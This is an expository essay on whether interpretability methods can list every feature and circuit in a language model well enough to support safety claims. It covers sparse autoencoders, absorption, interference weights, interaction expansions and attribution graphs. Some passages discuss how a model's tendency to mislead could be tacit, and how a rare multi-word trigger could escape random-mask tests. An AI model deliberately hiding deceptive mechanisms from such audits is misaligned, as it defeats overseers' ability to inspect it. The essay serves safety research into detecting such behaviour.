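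The same pressure can also leave gaps in what a latent responds to, an effect researchers call absorption. In Grindrod's example, a network has one feature for women's names and another for the name "Lily". Both are active whenever the text mentions a Lily, so fewer latents are active if the "Lily" latent points in a direction that covers both features and the general latent stays inactive. The general latent then responds only to women's names other than Lily, but someone who looked at a few examples would probably label it "women's names". This could mislead someone checking a list for safety. If they found the latent for false statements and confirmed that it never affects the model's answers, they would still have missed any kind of false statement that a more specific latent had absorbed.

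Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tried to fix these problems with Matryoshka autoencoders, which Grindrod describes. The latents come in nested groups, and training requires the first group to rebuild the activations by itself, then the first two groups together, and so on. This encourages the first group to be general and reduces both absorption and latents for combinations. But when Grindrod sampled 25 latents from one of these autoencoders, even the most general group included a latent for just-in-time compilation, a programming technique.

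Grindrod reports that Leask and colleagues (2025) used two experiments to argue that there is no canonical set of features for an autoencoder to find, so larger dictionaries would not eventually settle on the same units. In the first, smaller dictionaries lacked latents that would have improved them, so they were incomplete. In the second, latents in larger dictionaries broke down into latents from smaller ones, so they were not basic units. Grindrod considers the argument preliminary because it relies on only two autoencoders. It fits the San Francisco example, but neither experiment proves that the network itself has no preferred units, since an ideal method might find some that sparse autoencoders miss.

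### Features that vary continuously

Some properties may not come in separate units at all. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, so that 23:59 is close to 00:01. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can rebuild every point on the circle exactly, with at most two of them active at once. But more latents can do it with less total strength:

| Latents, evenly spaced | Average total strength |
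|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 1.013 |
| 32 | 1.003 |

The total approaches 1 but never reaches it, so training always rewards adding another latent, although the reward soon becomes tiny. No number of latents is right for this circle, and the number it gets depends on how many in the dictionary are not needed for other features.

Researchers call a shape like this a feature manifold, and manifolds can have more than one dimension. If a dictionary divided each dimension into ten steps, it would need ten latents for a line, a thousand for a three-dimensional shape and 10ᵈ for a shape with d dimensions. The curse of dimensionality would then recur within a single feature. The team that studied Claude 3 Sonnet thought it quite plausible that language models have manifolds with several dimensions. The calculation for the circle shows what would happen if they do, but not how common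 such manifolds are.

Grindrod raises a similar worry. A continuous space has a third direction between any two, so if every direction were a feature, nobody could count the features. He replies that we shouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between one for salt and one for air conditioning. So the space should be at least partly discrete, even if a few meanings, such as that of "tall", are continuous. This seems right about salt and air conditioning, but it relies on intuitions about meaning rather than on measurements of a network. It also doesn't work for the circle, where a point halfway between noon and one o'clock is meaningful.

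Listing whole manifolds might work better. The time of day would then be one item, described by a circle in a plane, however many latents a dictionary used for it. But a standard sparse autoencoder produces only the latents, so researchers would need a reliable way to tell which ones belong to the same manifold.

### Whether the latents are the network's features

If autoencoders were finding a fixed set of features, two that differed only in their random starting values should find the same ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found autoencoders very sensitive to their starting values and training settings. When two dictionaries of the same size only partly agree, their combined list is longer than either, and a third might make it longer still. The extra latents could be real features that the other run missed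 or artifacts of the training.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared to find the same sort of inconsistency between dictionaries of different sizes. It took 22 safety-related latents from the smallest Claude dictionary and looked for similar ones among those Anthropic had listed from the largest. Only 7 had a counterpart, and the 15 that didn't included latents for phishing attacks and for enriching nuclear material. But Anthropic's list was probably not exhaustive, so the comparison is weak evidence that the larger dictionary had lost any latents. One commenter was 80% confident that a search of the full dictionary would find at least some of the missing 15.

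Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data whose features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and generated activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct average number active at once.

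When every feature was equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, allows exactly the same number of latents to be active on every input, and it recovered 99.9% of the features. The layer was crowded, since the compressed-sensing formula k log(F/k) says that 20 active features out of 3,200 need a width of about 100, before constant factors, and the layer was exactly that wide. But TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to find the features, so the other three failed for some other reason.

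Korznikov and colleagues also ran a more realistic version of the experiment, in which some features were thousands of times as common as others. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other kinds of dictionary only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This resembles the frequency rule in Claude 3 Sonnet, except that these dictionaries had enough latents for every feature. Most of a dictionary's entries can therefore be wrong even when it has the right number of them.

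With a real language model, researchers have to judge a dictionary by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether these tests can tell a good dictionary from a bad one. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on the small model Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with control versions whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The controls did nearly as well:

| Test | Fully trained | Directions held near random |
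|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the second test, a language model described each latent from examples, and a separate copy used the description to predict which new passages would activate the latent. A high score therefore means that a description can capture when a latent is active. The last test involved edits such as making the model under study place Paris in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French.

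However, the controls had more freedom than their description suggests. Each direction had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but within that limit it could still turn far enough to reach an overlap of 0.6 with almost any feature. A typical random direction in this model has an overlap of about 0.02. Training could also freely adjust when each latent became active, and the written descriptions depend only on that. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and success in editing fell to about 0.6, but concepts were detected almost as well as before. Training the directions therefore improves a dictionary, but the usual tests don't show that its latents are the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues described their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

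Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips would be interchangeable, and a suitable collection could rebuild every word, but a reader could not learn from the strips what the words mean. Similarly, a set of latents that can rebuild a network's activations needn't be the set that the network uses. The number of alive latents is therefore not a count of features, even when most of the latents are easy to describe.

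### What if not everything is a feature?

The plan to list every feature assumes that everything a network does happens through features and that people can understand each feature separately. Critics within the field call this assumption the strong feature hypothesis. They accept that networks represent many things as directions, and the discovery of millions of latents supports this. But finding more latents can't show that the network contains nothing else.

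A system can have knowledge or a goal without representing it anywhere. A chess program that searches millions of positions may consistently choose one move over another without storing the reason in any variable. Bacteria act in ways that spread their genes, though they presumably have no representation of that aim. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge tacit. If a language model's tendency to mislead people were tacit, it would result from many ordinary features working together, and nobody would find it by looking for a deception feature.

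Some features may also make no sense by themselves. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to keep count, and the variable means little to someone who doesn't know what the program is doing. Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the text that activates it most strongly, which wouldn't help much with a counter. Even for simpler latents, the label may describe only part of what they do. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, Claude's "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. The label fits only its strongest activations, which the post estimates by eye to be less than a tenth of the total.

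The best reply is that even a tacit tendency has to come from some mechanism. The chess program's preference follows entirely from its code, though no single variable contains it. Likewise, a list of a network's parts and connections that accurately reproduced its computation would include whatever makes the model mislead people, even if no entry had that name. This is compatible with the proposal by Elhage and colleagues, who asked in a footnote for a check on circuits as well as features.

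This reply also makes it less important for the list to have a definite length, because an enumeration claim needs a complete list but not a unique one. An inspector can check a building room by room or one square metre at a time, provided the whole building is covered. Similarly, a dictionary could have one latent for San Francisco or eleven, as long as nothing was missing and someone understood what each latent did.

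That requirement is still difficult to meet, because the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were far from complete and absorption makes it hard to know what each latent covers. The reply also depends on checking how the parts work together.

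## Interactions between pairs and larger groups of features

Researchers found twelve million live latents, or features, in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. These form about 7 × 10¹³ pairs and 3 × 10²⁰ triples. At ten minutes a pair, one person would need about six billion working years to check the pairs alone. If researchers had to check every group of features separately, listing features would lead to an explosion much like the one they hoped to avoid.

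A list may not need to cover every group of features, because most groups never act together on ordinary text. Fewer than 300 of these latents were active on an average token, and 300 latents form only 44,850 pairs. Ten million tokens could therefore activate at most about 4.5 × 10¹¹ different pairs, or 0.6% of the total. A much smaller set of weights also determines how pairs interact, so most of these interactions are not separate facts about the network. Neither point is enough to establish a claim about all inputs, because an unusual prompt could activate a pair that ordinary text never does.

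### One table for all the pairs

When a latent in an early layer is active at strength a, it adds a times its writing direction, d, to the residual stream. A latent in a later layer takes the dot product of the residual stream with its reading direction, r, and becomes active if the result is above a threshold. If nothing between the two layers changes the signal, the early latent contributes a(r · d) to that result. The signal may also pass through other weights, such as those of an attention head with a fixed attention pattern. Those weights form an n × n matrix M, and the contribution becomes a(r · Md). The virtual weight from the early latent to the later one is therefore r · Md.

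The virtual weights between two layers fill a table with a row for each later latent and a column for each early one. If the three features in the triangle pass straight to a later layer that reads them along the same three directions, the table is:

| | From the first | From the second | From the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the first | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| To the second | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| To the third | −½ | −½ | 1 |

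Each row is minus the sum of the other two, so any two rows determine the third. This is because the signals all pass through a layer of width 2, which limits the table's rank to 2. In general, a layer of width n limits the rank to at most n, so all the rows are weighted sums of some n of them.

Two layers with 12 million latents each would have a table of 1.4 × 10¹⁴ entries. If the width were 4,096, the writing and reading directions would contain about 10¹¹ numbers in total, and M would contain only 17 million. The table would have nearly 1,500 times as many entries as there are numbers determining them. Training can't have set each entry independently, and nobody can edit one alone, because changing a direction or M alters many others.

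Calculating the table also takes only about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or roughly twenty minutes on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ a second. But a compact formula for the table doesn't show which entries matter. Someone who wants to know what can activate one dangerous latent has to consider all 12 million entries in its row, and most of them may be there only because of superposition.

### Useful weights and interference

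Suppose the network only needs to copy each of the triangle's features to the later layer. The ideal table would have 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. That table has rank 3, so a layer of width 2 can't produce it, and the entries of −½ arise because three features share two dimensions. Similarly, if a million features pass through a layer of width 4,096, the ideal table has a million entries of 1, but the real one also has about 10¹² unwanted entries with a typical size of at least 1/64.

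Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such unwanted entries interference weights. They trained a small network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and recover them, with each feature active 2% of the time. They measured how much each entry in the 100 × 100 table contributed to the network's performance. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful entries were again large and positive, but the interference was unrelated to that in the first network.

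In this simple case, the useful entries stand out by their size. To more closely resemble a language model, Olah and colleagues compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions and trained the network to imitate a more complicated set of connections. Useful and unwanted entries now overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. The language model that Bricken and colleagues studied shows a similar overlap for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text.

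Measuring an entry's effect on the loss is more reliable, but doing so for every entry in a large model takes too much compute. Olah and colleagues were already training dictionaries with tens of millions of latents and worried that they would eventually need billions, which would mean at least 10¹⁸ entries. They therefore tested scores that take less compute, including how often an entry had any effect and how large its effect was on average. The scores looked much more promising when judged by the share of the total benefit they kept than by the number of useful entries they found. The note describes all its results as preliminary.

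Several of these scores depend on how often latents are active together. One multiplies each virtual weight by the source latent's average activation across all tokens, counting that activation as zero wherever the target latent is inactive. A small weight between latents that are often active together can therefore score higher than a large weight between latents that never are, which scores zero. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, researchers found that many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because their two latents were never active together.

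A score of this kind describes the text it was calculated on. An entry that was never used in that sample would still have an effect if another prompt activated both latents. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think researchers can probably ignore these weights when studying a model's alignment, but they are not fully convinced, and they suggest that whether the weights can be ignored may determine whether anyone can analyse a whole network's mechanisms. Interference is an accidental product of compression, so it seems an unlikely place to find a mechanism that training built to deceive people. But an enumeration claim must also rule out harmful behaviour that arises by accident on prompts chosen by an attacker.

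### What the small entries add up to

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a trained transformer instead of a toy model. Their transformer has one layer, a width of 256 and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 transcoder latents and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, latents and outputs, which produced about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

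They scored each weight by its effectiveness, an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions on average. For some weights they also measured helpfulness, which is how much the model's loss rises when the weight is removed. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favoured "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight was interference, and its effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the token's most effective weights.

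Removing the least effective 70% of all the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, whereas the model's loss is 4.9 lower than that of random guessing. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07. Choosing weights by size instead of effectiveness gave far worse results. However, performance fell sharply when Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters.

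They also estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights, and about 48% of them improved the model's predictions on average:

| Share of the total benefit kept | Share of weights needed | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | 8 million |
| 99% | 13.6% | 45 million |

The numbers in the last column apply the sample's percentages to all 331 million weights. About 37 million weights therefore each contribute very little but together raise the share of the benefit from 90% to 99%. Even the shorter list has nearly three times as many entries as the model has parameters. Turner and colleagues caution that the effect of removing many weights at once may differ from the sum of the effects of removing each one. They suspect that better units than these tokens and latents might make the table much sparser.

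Large entries can also cancel. In the same model, one latent responds mainly to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. The latent also receives information about position through attention, and the two signals almost cancel, so their sum is roughly constant. Someone who read only the largest entries would conclude that the latent depends on position.

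The effect of dropping small entries depends on which latents are active, since interference mostly cancels in typical combinations but can add up in rare ones. If 300 active latents each have an unwanted weight of 1/64 to some later latent, their contributions typically add up to about 0.27, which a threshold could remove. If all the signs agree, they add up to 4.7, far more than a single useful weight of 1. It is not clear that any prompt could activate so many suitable latents at once, but researchers can't rule it out using a table that omits the small entries.

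Some newer methods build the sparse table directly. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses regression to predict each later latent as a weighted sum of earlier ones, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. On test circuits made of larger components, the method was about as accurate as methods that intervene on the model, and much faster. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty removes weak connections whether they are spurious or "genuine but small". A short list from this method therefore isn't evidence that the network has only a few connections.

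### Attention scores depend on two features at once

Calculating a virtual weight between latents on different tokens requires knowing the attention pattern, which itself depends on features. An attention head scores each available token, called a key, for the token it is processing, called the query. The softmax function converts these scores into shares that add up to 1, and the head copies information from each key in proportion to its share.

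Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, broke these scores into pairs of latents. If the activations are x at the query and y at the key, the score is x · Qy, where Q is a matrix that belongs to the head. Replacing x and y with sums of latents gives a term for each pair:

(strength of the query latent) × (strength of the key latent) × (d · Qd′)

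Here d and d′ are the two latents' directions, and a few more terms cover constants and reconstruction error. The numbers d · Qd′ form another table of limited rank, but each entry multiplies the strengths of two latents instead of one. If either latent is inactive, the other has no effect through that entry. With 300 latents active on each token, one head has 90,000 such terms for a single pair of tokens.

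The terms can explain behaviour that a fixed pattern leaves out. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to say whether it is true that a banana is yellow, its answer depended on the fruit and the colour together. Kamath and colleagues found two sets of heads that checked whether the two matched. "Banana" together with "yellow" raised the scores of one set and lowered those of the other, while "banana" together with "red" did the opposite. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" latent and strengthened a "red" one at the query in the yellow case, the answer changed from yes to no.

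*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns similar terms into rules, each of which raises or lowers an output feature when one feature follows another in the text. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) try to shorten the table in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* by splitting the space in which queries and keys meet into a few low-rank parts that people can interpret. A head gives a high score when features of the query and key line up within one of these parts. If a few parts cover most of what a head does, nobody needs to read its pairs one by one.

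Even a complete table of pairs wouldn't explain where a head attends, because the softmax makes each token's share of the attention depend on the other tokens' scores. A token with a score of 2 receives 88% of the attention if the only other token scores 0, but 12% if the other token scores 4. The share therefore depends on features throughout the prompt. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of all the tokens, but they have no automatic way to find which of the other tokens matter. The head also copies information, so a later latent can depend jointly on one latent that sets the query, another that sets the key and a third that the head copies.

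Heads also form chains. At each layer, a signal can pass through any one head or skip them all. Across ten layers with 32 heads each, that gives 33¹⁰, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁵, possible routes between the same two latents. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by describing the residual stream with new latents at every layer, so that each connection crosses only one layer. But this removed the linear connections through the feed-forward layers that transcoders had provided, so their explanations may apply only to the prompt being analyzed.

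### Multiplicative layers and thresholds

Multiplication also occurs outside attention. In a bilinear layer, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. If the sums are p₁x + p₂y and q₁x + q₂y, their product contains xy with a coefficient of p₁q₂ + p₂q₁. Describing the layer in terms of features requires a table with an entry for each combination of two input features and one output feature. With 12 million input features and 12 million output features, the table has about 1.7 × 10²¹ entries.

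As with the table of pairs, the entries are determined by far fewer numbers than there are entries, because each neuron contributes only two lists of input weights and one list of output weights. A bilinear layer has no thresholds, and each output is a sum of products of two inputs, so the three-way table describes the layer exactly. Many language models use a gated version, in which one of each neuron's two weighted sums of inputs passes through a nonlinear function before the sums are multiplied. A three-way table can only approximate this version.

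A ReLU neuron can combine any number of inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up ten features, each either off or on at strength 1, and subtracts 9 before applying the ReLU. The output is 1 when all ten features are on and 0 when nine or fewer are. The ANDs that Adler and Shavit counted are the smallest case, with two inputs. A table of virtual weights would list the ten connections, but a reader would also need the threshold to see that the features affect the output only when all ten are on.

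The table and the thresholds together describe this neuron completely with only eleven numbers. Researchers could therefore list the parts of such a network without listing every group. Working out what the parts will do is still difficult, because the number of combinations of active inputs doubles with each added input.

### Expanding a function into groups

A standard method counts interactions in groups of any size. A set of s on/off switches has 2ˢ possible settings. A function's outputs at those settings can be rewritten as 2ˢ coefficients, one for each group of switches, including the empty group. One version is named after the economist John Harsanyi, who introduced it in a 1958 thesis on bargaining. In this version, the output at any setting is the sum of the coefficients of every group whose switches are all on.

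Suppose the output is 0 with both switches off, 1 with only the first on, 2 with only the second on, and 5 with both on. The single switches have coefficients of 1 and 2. These add up to 3, so the pair has a coefficient of 5 − 3 = 2. The coefficient of a larger group is the output with exactly that group on, minus the coefficients of all the smaller groups inside it.

The Fourier version also has a coefficient for every group, but it counts each one positively when an even number of the group's switches are on and negatively when the number is odd. The two versions contain the same information, and yet one can be short when the other is long. For ten switches, the numbers of nonzero coefficients are:

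| Output | Harsanyi | Fourier |
|---|---|---|
| The number of switches on | 10 | 11 |
| 1 if all ten are on, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 1 if an odd number are on, otherwise 0 | 1,023 | 2 |
| The number on minus 3, after a ReLU | 848 | 1,024 |

A single neuron with ten weights and a threshold can compute the function in the last row. Its output never exceeds 7, but its largest Harsanyi coefficient is 28, because large positive and negative coefficients cancel. A very simple mechanism can therefore produce a long list of interactions, and whether a network has few interactions depends on the expansion used.

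### Evidence that few groups matter

Quanshi Zhang and several colleagues have studied Harsanyi interactions in neural networks. One of their papers, *Where we have arrived in proving the emergence of sparse interaction primitives in DNNs* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024), gives theoretical reasons to expect only a few large coefficients. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea but uses the Fourier version, which averages outputs, because Harsanyi coefficients can amplify noise. The Harsanyi coefficient of a group of ten switches combines 1,024 outputs, so an error of 0.01 in each could add up to more than 10.

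SPEX treats the words, sentences or image patches in a single input as switches, and turns one off by replacing it with a mask. The model's output at each setting is one number, such as its score for calling a film review positive. A method that scores words separately misses that "never" and "fails" together make a compliment in "Her acting never fails to impress".

An input with hundreds of words has too many settings to test them all. Kang and colleagues choose masks that let them measure sums of coefficients, as if they had sorted all 2ˢ coefficients at random into 256 bins and added up each bin. If only a few coefficients are large, many bins will contain just one of them. Flipping chosen switches changes that coefficient's sign in a pattern that identifies its group, much as an error-correcting code recovers a damaged message. The method repeats this with three different sortings and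 handles inputs with about 1,000 parts.

The faithfulness of SPEX's short formula is the share of variance it explains in the model's outputs when parts of the input are randomly masked. For long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score each part separately. In one example, GPT-4o mini usually gave the wrong answer to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. SPEX traced part of the error to an interaction between "pulling", "lever" and two uses of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version.

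The formulas used only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent of the possible coefficients. This percentage is so small mainly because the number of possible coefficients, 2ˢ, is so large. For an input of 350 words, it would amount to about 2,300 coefficients.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model runs about tenfold. It fits a simpler model made of decision trees to the original model's outputs under masking, then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for captioned images, about 200 coefficients were as faithful as the full set of trees. The approach works because large interactions tend to contain smaller ones that also matter. In 20 examples from each task, removing one switch from an important group left a group that was also important more than 80% of the time.

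Butler and colleagues also tested for interactions inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used attention heads as the switches, turning a head off by setting its output to zero, and measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. They studied three blocks of three layers each, near the beginning, middle and end of the model. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in the deeper layers. By taking interactions into account, they could also remove heads with less loss of accuracy than with a method that scored heads separately. This shows that combinations of components matter, but a head is a large component that can take part in many unrelated mechanisms.

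### From a few interactions to a few mechanisms

None of these experiments used latents as switches. The method might allow it, since SPEX can handle enough switches to cover 300 active latents, even though these form about 2 × 10⁹⁰ groups. But sparsity among words doesn't imply sparsity among latents. Two strong internal signals can cancel, as the position signals did in the tiny transformer, so that neither appears in an expansion over words. A single neuron can also produce hundreds of coefficients.

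The search favours small groups. Kang and colleagues designed SPEX mainly for groups of up to five switches and warn that it can fail when the interactions aren't sparse. Butler and colleagues report that their trees perform worse when large interactions don't contain smaller ones. They measured how often this nesting occurs in formulas that SPEX had already fitted, so the result is weak evidence about interactions that SPEX can't find. A high faithfulness score is better evidence because it measures how well a formula matches the model's actual outputs, but it is an average over random masks.

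That average can hide the kind of mechanism that a safety check is meant to find. Suppose a model behaves differently only when ten particular words are all present. A random mask keeps all ten about once in 1,024 tries. If the outputs have a variance of 1 and the mechanism changes the output by 1, it accounts for about 0.1% of the variance. A formula with a faithfulness of 0.9 could miss about a hundred such mechanisms. In the Fourier version, each mechanism is also spread over 1,024 coefficients of about 0.001, so none of those coefficients would probably be among the 200 largest.

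The experiments on words and image patches also explain one input at a time. An interaction between the fourth and ninth words of one review has no fixed meaning in another, so a list of 200 coefficients can't be reused. Latents would make better switches in this respect because the same latent can appear in many prompts. Researchers could then compare lists across prompts to see whether the same groups recur or new prompts keep adding new ones.

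## Circuits that change with the input

Different prompts activate different features, and the network may connect them into a different circuit each time. With 12 million features and up to 100 active at once, there are about 10⁵⁵⁰ possible activity patterns. This count uses a formula from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, which adds up the number of patterns with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100 active features. Nearly all the patterns have exactly 100, since there are about 120,000 times as many with 100 active features as with 99. If up to 300 features can be active, which is close to the average for Claude 3 Sonnet, the total is about 10¹⁵⁰⁹.

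If every pattern needed its own explanation, listing features would not reduce the work. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are also 10⁵⁵⁰ prompts of exactly 110 tokens, so checking every pattern would take as many checks as testing all of those prompts. Ten trillion tokens of ordinary text can produce at most 10¹³ patterns in one layer, so almost none of the possible patterns occur there. But a claim about all inputs has to cover every pattern that some prompt could produce. The only way to avoid checking them one by one is to work out what the network does with a pattern from what it does with its parts.

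### One linear function for each pattern

The extreme case is a network made only of ReLU neurons, in which every pattern of active neurons has its own linear function. Once we know which neurons are active, we can delete the others, and the rest of the network only multiplies and adds. Suppose a network has one input, x, and two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1). Its output is the first minus twice the second:

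| Input | Active neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Neither | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | The first | x |
| Above 1 | Both | 2 − x |

The two neurons could have four patterns, but the second is never active without the first, so the network has only three pieces. The inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. Neighbouring regions usually have different linear functions.

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, studied how many pieces such a network can have. N neurons have 2ᴺ patterns, so the network can have at most 2ᴺ pieces. A single-layer network with few inputs has far fewer. With two inputs, each neuron switches between on and off at a straight line in the plane, and N lines divide a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 pieces. For 96 neurons, the maximum is 4,657.

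Extra layers allow many more pieces because they can fold the input space. In the example above, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. This folds the interval in half, so a later layer receives the same value for x = 0.3 and x = 1.7. Any detail that the later layer adds therefore appears twice, once in mirror image. A layer with more neurons can fold the interval more times, and each further layer multiplies the number of copies. Montúfar and colleagues used this construction to show that the maximum number of pieces grows exponentially with depth.

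Training doesn't seem to find such weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, counted the regions in small networks before, during and after training. Some of these networks had two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, which is small enough to compare with the theory:

| Two inputs, three layers of 32 neurons | Regions |
|---|---|
| Upper limit, 2⁹⁶ | 8 × 10²⁸ |
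| Folding construction | 35 million |
| Measured before training | About 4,600 |

The measured number of regions is close to the maximum for a single layer of 96 neurons, as if the extra depth made no difference. Hanin and Rolnick then trained the networks to memorise random labels for random points, a task where more regions should help, but the number never rose above a small multiple of its starting value. They explain that a network gets many regions only if its neurons switch on and off repeatedly as the input changes. This requires either very steep responses or precisely placed thresholds, as in the folding construction, and both seem hard to learn.

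This result is less reassuring for language models. Hanin and Rolnick measured regions only along lines and planes, and their limit on the average number of regions grows roughly as N to the power of the number of inputs. A feed-forward layer in a language model might have 16,384 neurons that take input from a residual stream of width 4,096. If these were ReLU neurons, the single-layer formula would give about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ regions. There is little reason to expect a short list of patterns, even though many of these regions would contain no activations that a real prompt can produce, and most current models use smoother functions than the ReLU, which have no exact regions.

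There is better reason to doubt that each pattern is a separate mechanism. A folding network with one input and ten layers of 32 neurons has about 10¹⁵ regions, but anyone who understands one fold and knows that the network repeats it understands them all. Montúfar and colleagues describe such a network as reusing its computations exponentially often. The number of regions is therefore a poor measure of how much there is to understand. Researchers need to compare the circuits for different prompts to find out whether language models reuse their parts this way.

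### How researchers trace the circuit for one prompt

Each of Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs describes the circuit for one prompt. In one example, they gave an 18-layer language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG".

Researchers first run the model on the prompt and record how much each attention head attends to each token, as well as the factors by which the model rescales its activations between layers. They then replace the feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder and add back any part of those layers' output that its latents fail to reconstruct. On this prompt, the resulting model has exactly the same activations and output as the original.

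The nodes of the graph are the tokens, the latents active at each position, the reconstruction errors and the most likely outputs. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the connections into a latent by working backwards from it through the model, with the attention and rescaling fixed at their recorded values. This gives the effect of each earlier node on the latent along all the direct routes between them. The connections into a latent add up to the total that must exceed its threshold for the latent to be active.

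These graphs are much easier to draw with latents than with neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so circuits made of neurons can become intractably large. But even with latents, the graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections.

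Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph by estimating each node's influence on the output. They ignore the signs of the connections and rescale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a route is the product of the connections along it, and a node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its routes to the output. Suppose the output receives ¾ of its input from latent A and ¼ from latent B, and B receives half of its own input from A. The influence of A is then ¾ + ¼ × ½ = 0.875. If M is the matrix of rescaled connections, the sum over routes of every length is M + M² + M³ + …, which equals (I − M)⁻¹ − I. A computer can calculate this without listing the routes.

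Pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. For another acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared several thresholds:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the graph's nodes comes from latents and tokens still in the graph, giving more weight to influential nodes. This graph is unusually small; a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. People then group the remaining latents that play the same role on the prompt. For example, three latents for "Digital" form one group because all that matters here is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that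 worked for all their cases.

In the finished graph for "DAG", latents for each word activate latents for its first letter, and these lead to latents for saying "DA" and then "DAG". When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the latents for a word, the latents for its first letter weakened, as expected from the graph.

### Why the graph describes only one prompt

The graph is specific to its prompt because the attention pattern is fixed. If a head gives "Digital" 90% of its attention, every connection that passes from "Digital" through the head is multiplied by 0.9. On another prompt, the head might give the same word 10%, and those connections would be one-ninth as strong. The graph shows the effect of the attention but not what caused it. "National", for example, had very little influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends.

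A graph also omits latents that are inactive on its prompt. A slightly different prompt might activate one that was just below its threshold and change the result. Ameisen and colleagues compare their substitute model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. When they perturbed the substitute and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. They kept the original attention pattern fixed, so the tests don't cover cases where a change in the prompt changes that pattern.

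A graph often fails to explain even the prompt it was built for. The Anthropic researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with this method estimated that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples were among the successes. The estimate is a rough personal judgement about prompts they chose themselves, so the rate for ordinary text could be quite different.

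Other researchers can now make such graphs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, replicated and extended the method. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a way to automate labelling latents, which is slow by hand. This reduces the work for each graph but not the number of graphs, and if every prompt needed its own graph, there would be as many graphs as prompts.

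### How much circuits have in common

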